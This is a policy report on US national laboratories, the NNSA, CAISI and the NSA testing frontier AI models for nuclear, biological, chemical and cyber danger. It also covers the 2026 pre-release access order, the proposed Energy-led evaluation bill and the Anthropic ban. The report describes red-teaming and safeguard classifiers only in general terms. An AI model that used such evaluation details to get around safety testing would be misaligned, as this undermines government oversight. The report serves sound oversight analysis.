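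Anthropic reported no detection rate for real traffic, and one would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), developers can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a weapon. Invented prompts probably make the task look easier than it is, because the people who write them know in advance which ones are harmful.

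Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the project is security theater. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong argument against the idea that Claude could recite a secret design, but a weaker one if a model can help by explaining public physics, correcting mistakes or connecting scattered facts, which it could do without having seen a secret. The NNSA's red-teaming results might settle the question, but they aren't public. Khlaaf's argument also wouldn't apply to a model like the one on Venado if scientists gave it secret documents.

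Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It also said the NNSA was still evaluating its models. Six months later, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Biological and chemical risk

In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is public, but laboratory work takes practical skill, so testers need to know whether a model can help an unskilled person do that work.

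OpenAI had already run a study comparing written answers from people who had a language model with answers from people who had only the internet, on tasks related to creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised experts' average score by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study did not test whether anyone could carry out the physical work.

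In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy in biology laboratory work and the share of tasks they completed. Participants would carry out safe, standard procedures as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Los Alamos could run this test because it has biology laboratories as well as experts.

A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that people without expertise had learned, with guidance from AI, to engineer *E. coli* to produce insulin and then to purify the insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can "uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex experiments, for good or harmful purposes.

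That would be an important finding, but the laboratory's summary doesn't give enough information to judge it. It omits how many people took part, how many succeeded, and how a group without AI performed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the equipment, the instructions or the participants' own ability.

The laboratory had some independence. It paid for the study from its budget for staff-proposed research, and its ethics board approved the work. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked.

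This project also offers the clearest sign of early access in any of the laboratories' published work. In July 2024, OpenAI said that the evaluations would include its "currently unreleased real-time voice systems". Spoken help could be very useful to a novice whose hands are busy at a laboratory bench. But the 2025 summary does not name the models the participants used, so it is unclear whether Los Alamos tested the voice system before its public release.

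In chemistry, Argonne and Livermore have worked on a set of questions called CHEMRISK, which focuses on properties that matter for explosives. Cappello and colleagues report a first trial on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and o1 both got every question right when matching molecules to their names, and scored 60% on predicting the products of reactions. GPT-4o scored 40% on predicting molecular properties, and o1 scored 100%. Every score is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five questions of each kind. The trial shows that the two laboratories can write such a test, but it's too small to be good evidence of what the models can do.

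### Which of the four jobs have they done?

The laboratories have shown that they can use frontier models for research. They have mostly used the cheapest kind of access, and none of the published studies needed an unreleased model. The Berkeley agent suggests that much of the benefit comes from what laboratory staff build around the model.

The laboratories have also shown that they can test models for danger, most convincingly in the nuclear field, where the NNSA's knowledge led to a safeguard that Anthropic deployed. But the NNSA's first tests were on a model already available to the public. Testing that could delay a release would need earlier access, a deadline for results and a developer willing to wait. The laboratories have not yet shown publicly that they can work under those conditions.

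The only evidence on how the laboratories hold a developer's weights comes from Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos has shown that it can receive the weights and run them on an isolated network. It is unknown whether it can protect them from a determined thief. OpenAI's o3 is fairly easy to protect, because it became less valuable to steal as developers released better models. An unreleased model would attract much more capable thieves.

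None of the published accounts of the jam, the nuclear tests or the biology study describes a laboratory monitoring how a developer uses its own models. The classifier comes closest, but Anthropic runs it, mainly to monitor its customers, and the NNSA tested it on invented prompts rather than real conversations. At Los Alamos, the developer was meant to monitor the laboratories, since OpenAI had promised to review how they used its model in nuclear security work.

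## Which agencies see unreleased models now?

Two federal bodies have the main roles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers and has seen some before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under a June 2026 executive order. Neither arrangement guarantees the Department of Energy access to unreleased models. A national laboratory may still see one if a developer invites it to, as OpenAI planned to do with its voice system at Los Alamos.

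| Body | Role under the June 2026 order | What is known about its access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps lead; its director designates covered frontier models | Reportedly uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos; won't say whether any developer has given it an unreleased system |
| CAISI | None stated, but officials must consult its parent agency | More than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models |
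| Treasury Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Help lead | None reported |
| Department of Energy | None stated | Possible access through individual projects |

### What the order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave a preview to 150 recipients who work on cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

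1. A benchmark. Officials develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. Designation. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. Access. The developer of a covered model can let the government use it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
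4. Partners. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The same section rules out using any of this to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because developers could cooperate without delaying their releases.

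A developer can refuse to provide access but has no say over the designation, a point made by Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, in a quote published by Breaking Defense. However, the NSA can hardly test a model it can't use, so a developer that refused access could probably delay the designation until it released the model to somebody.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although many press reports described them as a review before public release. It also notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on June 1 and to the public on July 1, the government could start using it on May 2, 60 days before the public. If the developer and the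 government never agreed on a public release, the model could stay with them and their chosen partners indefinitely.

The order does not specify whether "access" means logging in to the model or hosting it. It does require protections for the developer's intellectual property and against misuse by government insiders. These protections would matter much more if the government held the weights.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or help an engineer with a nuclear weapon, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. The order therefore leaves out the dangers the laboratories are best qualified to test for.

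### Where the Department of Energy could fit in

The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security lead the work. Defense acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They must also consult the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

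The order does not mention the Department of Energy, which could help design the process only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate" with which the three leaders coordinate. The Genesis order doesn't assign the department a role in that process either.

A laboratory could still receive a model. Under the order, developers give access to "the Federal Government", not to the NSA by name, so the three leaders could send a model to the NNSA for nuclear testing. The NSA could also pay laboratory staff to help with the benchmark, as the CIA already pays Sandia for other work. But in each case another agency would decide whether the laboratory took part.

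Three days after the order, Trump signed a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, that does give the energy secretary a task. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy secretary, the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA must work with industry to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and research. The laboratories might learn a good deal about how developers protect their model weights from theft, but the directive does not entitle them to use the models.

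The Congressional Research Service also found that the order provides no new money and does not settle who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The department's laboratories could take on some of that work, since they have the computers and staff for it.

### Models that a developer never releases

The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period never starts if a developer has no plan to release a model to anyone. The process can begin early only if the developer chooses to ask the government whether a model "under development" would qualify as covered.

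This is a serious gap for anyone who wants the government to act as a counterweight. Mills found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do, the order might never cover the strongest models, even though it would cover weaker ones headed to customers.

Officials may be doing more than the order requires. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name the models or the sources. If the report is right, the NSA has some influence over models that the public has never heard of, though it could still examine only what developers chose to show it.

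### A framework that the public can't read

The administration finished the framework for voluntary access in early August 2026, about when it was due. An official confirmed this to reporters on August 3 but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

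The next day, officials went through the text with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. 高 (2026) gives the fullest account in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The companies were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been quite final. Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single official in charge.

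At the meeting, officials told the companies that the testing would not cover open-weight models. The exclusion fits the administration's wish for the world to adopt American open models, which Cairncross described in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). It is odd from a security standpoint, because testing before release matters more for open models. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

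The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because other governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several American models before their release.

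Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. But the government could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Publishing the list of agencies that receive models would show whether the Department of Energy is one of them, and would reveal very little to an attacker.

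### How voluntary is it?

Developers gained a reason to cooperate in June 2026. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order's ban on licensing didn't prevent this, because the ban limits only what officials can do under its own section of the order. The government later lifted the restrictions.

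Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. According to 高, officials had to approve each partner. On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

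The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, although the foundation is on the political right and the center is on the left. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the government can use its power as a buyer to impose requirements that the order disclaims. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a request for early access.

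The sequence makes it hard to believe that a large developer feels free to refuse, although two models are a small sample and OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway. Early access for the laboratories could therefore become routine without any new law, if the White House wanted them to have it.

Whoever reviews the models might also influence who else gets them. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but if the list of partners is secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had happened.

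### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has the longest record of testing models before release. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the two developers later renegotiated them to fit CAISI's new instructions. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

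The original agreements gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. They did not require the institute to publish its results, and developers could choose not to take part. Like the June order, the agreements focused on public release, although CAISI's experience with unreleased models suggests that developers sometimes provide more access than the agreements call for.

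CAISI is a civilian body inside an agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. The June order doesn't mention CAISI and gives its parent agency only a consulting role. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are accurate, the public has lost one of its few independent sources on what these models can do.

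The laboratories are linked to this work through TRAINS, a task force the institute created in November 2024 to test models for risks to national security. Its members included the Department of Energy and ten of the national laboratories, along with the NSA and other defense and civilian agencies. They were to share expertise and jointly red-team models for nuclear, biological and other dangers. The task force gave laboratory staff a plausible route to unreleased models, although its announcement did not promise access. CAISI deals with the developers and the laboratories supply the specialists, which may suit the laboratories better than negotiating with each developer themselves.

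### What the NSA gets

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say which models the agency used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

The agency wants the models for its own work as well as for testing. The June memorandum tells intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos found vulnerabilities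 in highly sensitive government systems during a separate exercise with intelligence agencies (KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

This is a more convincing example of early access than anything the laboratories have published, if the NSA's versions include the one that Anthropic withheld from the public. But the arrangement was fragile. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export control dispute because another part of the government had restricted it.

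CAISI has tested dozens of models, and the NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude on nuclear questions whose answers few people at the NSA could grade. VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models is therefore too strong, though it is more plausible for hacking and code-breaking.

The intelligence agencies gained more influence in October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. The force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Clayton also oversees the NSA,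 which designates covered models.

### Whom did developers tell about the weaknesses in encryption?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the agencies they had told.

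Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about the discoveries, and that private talks with the administration had been going on since the summer. By this account, the government knew months before the public did. None of these accounts mentions the Department of Energy.

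Energy officials may have heard through other channels. They had good reason to want to know, since the weapons laboratories rely on encryption to protect nuclear secrets. They would have learned something by December 2, when the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

Developers naturally took this discovery to the NSA, which makes and breaks codes. If a model discovered a new route to a nuclear weapon, they might go to the NNSA instead. So the case is good evidence of whom developers trust on cryptography, but weaker evidence of whom they would tell about other dangers.

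As far as anyone has said, the developers shared information with the government. They didn't say they had also given it the unreleased models, let alone the weights. Information is enough for some purposes. The government could warn network owners without being able to repeat the discovery. But it depended on the companies to notice the problem and report it honestly, and nobody outside can check how promptly they did so, because the companies are withholding the exact dates.

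The government may also have tried to slow the research. According to VandeHei, the administration asked developers to pause it, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA then disputed the reports. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reported that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a reply to such a request.

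### Bills that would give the job to Energy

Congress could assign the testing to the Department of Energy, and some senators have considered it. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for overseeing extreme AI risks. They listed the department as one option for doing the work, along with the Commerce Department, an interagency coordinating body, and a new agency. Romney and several colleagues chose Commerce in a bill they introduced that December.

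The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put the Department of Energy in charge of evaluating advanced AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the scale of 2025's largest models. The program would run classified tests and red-teaming, and look for risks such as a loss of human control or an adversary using the system as a weapon.

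Developers would have to take part. If the secretary asked, they would have to hand over whatever the program needed, which could include:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its design and training

A developer that refused could not legally deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A rich developer might be able to afford the fine, so the deployment ban would probably be the stronger threat.

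Unlike the June order, the bill would make participation compulsory, let the department demand the weights, and extend the tests beyond hacking. The duty to cooperate also falls on the developer and does not depend on a release date, so it could probably apply to a model that a company kept for itself.

Developers can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whereas the NSA's benchmark requires a working model and somebody willing to share it. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be better at hacking than an older one above the threshold. A law could use computing power to decide who must report and capability to decide which models need close attention.

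Collecting the weights would itself create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that even the voluntary framework could concentrate sensitive details about models in federal systems, where attackers might look for them. A department that held the weights of every frontier model would be a much more attractive target. The secretary could reduce the risk by testing most models on the developers' machines and demanding weights only when a test required them.

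The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within its first year, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The bill mentions nationalization as one option. Developers would dislike that provision, and it may make the rest of the bill harder to pass.

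Several newer proposals compete with Hawley and Blumenthal's. Tech Policy Press reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and that the AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of serious incidents. 高 reports that Anthropic favors mandatory tests and letting the government block dangerous models, while Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary audits.

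The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it. The bill will expire if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

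## What happened at the laboratories when the government barred Anthropic's models?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Department of Energy had no part in the dispute, but within a week it was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. A federal court blocked the order a month later, and Lawrence Berkeley has offered Claude to its staff since then. It is unclear whether Lawrence Livermore ever cut off its staff's access to Claude, or whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude for nuclear risks.

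The order applied to civilian laboratories too. The Department of Energy moved more slowly than some other agencies, which may have limited the damage until the court intervened.

### The dispute

The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic refused to drop its ban on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

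The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do. It said that a company restricting lawful uses was inserting itself into the chain of command and putting troops at risk. The Washington Post, as cited by Salem, reported that the talks came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

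Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operations. Anthropic said the compromise wording the Pentagon had offered contained legal language that would let officials ignore the limits at will. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits reasonable and said language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

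Both positions are defensible, and a buyer who can't agree on terms with a supplier normally goes to another one. The Pentagon did that, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. But the government also punished Anthropic. About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted his order to all agencies on social media. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on a system.

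Members of both parties criticized the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called it a dangerous misuse of the law, and Neil Chilson, a Republican former official, saw "massive overreach" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

### Did the ban cover the laboratories?

In his post, Trump told "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", according to Fortune (2026). He allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" (the Defense Department). O'Brien and Toropin took this to mean that only the Pentagon got the extra time, while FedScoop took it to cover any agency using the technology at various levels. If O'Brien and Toropin were right, civilian agencies got no time to adjust, even though the quarrel was with the Pentagon.

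It was also unclear whether an order to agencies applied to the contractors that run nearly all the laboratories. An AI adviser at another civilian agency said officials there didn't know whether contractors could keep using Claude for their own work, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows'* (2026).

Hegseth's announcement created a separate problem because he said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to most of the laboratories, because they do some work for the Defense Department. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported on March 2 that federally funded laboratories did not know whether keeping Claude would put their government work at risk.

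The formal notice Anthropic received two days later was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a military contract, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. On that reading, a Livermore chemist could use Claude for battery research but not for a project the Pentagon was funding.

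### How the laboratories and other agencies responded

An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Department of Energy was following the president's direction by reviewing its current contracts, along with every use of Anthropic's technology. The department gave The Hill much the same answer on March 17, almost three weeks after the order, and had still not announced a decision.

Other civilian agencies moved much faster. Less than an hour after Trump's post, the Department of Health and Human Services told its AI leaders that it would disable Claude. Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work, and some lost chats and code. A leader at the department told The Hill that this was "a waste of government resources". None of these agencies had received formal orders, and one federal technology official suggested that some political appointees were acting on the social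 media post alone.

| Body | After the February order | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Reviewed all contracts and uses | Berkeley offered Claude, including Fable |
| Health and Human Services | Disabled Claude within hours | Unclear |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Ended its cheap deal and stopped listing Anthropic's products | Restored them in April |
| Treasury | Moved about 100 engineers to other coding tools | Unclear |
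| State Department | Prepared to remove Claude from its chatbot | Unclear |
| Pentagon | Started moving to other models | About 90% done by September 10 |
| NSA | Unclear | Parts of it lost Mythos 5 in June |

The best evidence from a laboratory comes from Berkeley, whose IT division published *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (Van Every, 2026) on March 3. The notice directed staff to guidance on using Claude "in light of recent federal direction". Whether Berkeley suspended Claude at that point is unclear. The later terms for CBorg, its AI portal, cover Claude through Google's and Amazon's clouds. Berkeley Lab's *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* also mentions Fable, a model that did not exist until months after the order. Berkeley therefore either kept Claude or brought it back.

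Livermore had more to lose, because it had made Claude available to its whole workforce. Neither the laboratory nor the department seems to have announced what happened to those accounts. A sudden cutoff on that scale would probably have attracted press attention, as the one at Health and Human Services did, but the apparent lack of coverage is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

At least two other laboratories were at an earlier stage. Idaho was testing Claude for coding and other tasks. Brookhaven had approved Claude for Government and tentatively planned to offer it from March, having first aimed for January (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026). Staff were to get it free until August 2026. The free access may have depended on GSA's low-cost deal with Anthropic, which GSA ended on the day of Trump's order.

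### The nuclear-risk work

Testing Claude for nuclear risks was the hardest part of the department's work with Anthropic to replace. A programmer who loses Claude can use ChatGPT instead, but testing ChatGPT would not show the NNSA whether Claude was dangerous.

Trump's order stated no exception for safety testing. Testing whether a model will help someone build a bomb is arguably a use of Anthropic's technology, so a cautious official might have stopped the work. The NNSA said only that it was part of the department's review.

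The ban probably didn't threaten the partnership's classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and could keep doing so without the government. But Anthropic could lose the NNSA's help in updating it as models improved. A pause in NNSA testing in March would have been badly timed, because it would have fallen in the last weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, its most capable model yet. That announcement came in early April, just as the first court ruling was taking effect.

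The president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, citing national security, but one of those uses was the NNSA's work checking whether Claude itself was a national security threat. Stopping that work could have hurt the government more than Anthropic. The NNSA would have lost its ability to examine a model that millions of people were using, while Anthropic would have lost free expert advice.

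### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's designation while the case continued. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the ban or instructing any employee or contractor to follow it. The inclusion of contractors matters because they employ nearly all the laboratories' staff. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) lists the Department of Energy among the agencies bound by the order.

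Lin thought the government's response did not fit its stated worry. If it feared for the chain of command, she wrote, "the Department of War could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The broader measures seemed designed to punish the company. The court also found that officials had assembled almost the entire record supporting the designation within two days, according to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*. The day after they finished, a senior Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

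Lin delayed the injunction by seven days, so the ban was in force for 34 days. GSA then restored Anthropic's products to its chatbot and purchasing list (GSA, 2026). Swift (2026) reported that by April 6, agencies were telling federal workers who had lost Claude for Government that they could log in again.

Under the injunction, any agency could still drop Claude for an ordinary reason, such as price or quality, as long as it followed the usual rules. A laboratory director who wanted to avoid trouble with the White House could legally have let a Claude contract lapse, and this would have been hard to detect.

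The government decided to appeal the order halting the ban (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). The district court later ruled for Anthropic without a trial, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process.

The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a separate law, known as section 4713, and Anthropic had to challenge that label in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington. A&O Shearman noted in the spring that the label remained in effect. It probably does not stop a laboratory from using Claude for civilian science, but it could matter when Sandia or Livermore works for the Pentagon.

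### The June cutoff and foreign scientists

On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, even inside the United States. US export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. The directive covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, according to Fortune (2026), so it would also have covered a German physicist at Argonne.

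In practice, Americans at the laboratories lost access to the models along with foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. Older Claude models stayed available throughout, so scientists could keep working with a somewhat weaker model.

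If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the effect on the laboratories would have been much more uneven. They rely heavily on researchers from abroad, and teams would have had to split their work according to who could use the model. There is no sign that any laboratory had to do this in June, but it could happen if the government imposes similar controls again, since developers may have better ways to verify users by then.

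The controls on Mythos 5 ended in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic supply the model to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. It is unclear whether any laboratory was among them. Newsday (2026) reported that even after the controls ended on June 30, only US-based organizations approved by the federal government could have access to the model. A laboratory that wanted Anthropic's strongest available model therefore needed permission from the government as well as from the company.

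This cutoff had a different cause from the one in February. The administration's stated concern was cybersecurity, after Amazon researchers reported a risk in the models. Personal relations also seem to have made the dispute worse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly dismissed the Amazon report and enlisted a security expert whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat". A White House official told Axios that the administration had never wanted the shutdown but "our hands were tied". Scientists at the laboratories had no influence over these events.

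### The defense side

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The headline of another version of the story, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon meanwhile kept replacing Claude, as the injunction allowed. On September 10, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The six months Trump had allowed in February had ended two weeks earlier. Michael also expected the Washington appeals court to rule on the remaining designation within a month or two (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off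 Anthropic by October*).

Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". Another official, who was anonymous, told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and used it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference mostly on features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

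The Pentagon was finishing its removal of Anthropic in September, and in October Anthropic was among the companies pledging resources to the Genesis consortium. The Department of Energy, a civilian host, seems to have recovered from the dispute more fully than the Pentagon. But its laboratories owed much of that recovery to a court, and some to the White House, which had by then repaired relations with the company. The department's civilian status did not protect the laboratories in February, when the department promptly followed the president's direction to review its contracts.

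### Would a second supplier or a hosted copy have helped?

Agencies that already used several models coped better. Treasury's engineers moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, and a spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop. The State Department had built its chatbot to work with multiple models, so it could remove Claude and keep the rest. Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute.

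Berkeley's portal already worked this way, so its staff could have switched to another model if Claude had become unavailable. Livermore was more vulnerable because it had chosen Claude for its largest unclassified rollout. Switching also gets harder as laboratories build more around one model. If Anthropic's engineers connect Claude to scientific instruments as planned, those connections may need rewriting and testing before another model can use them.

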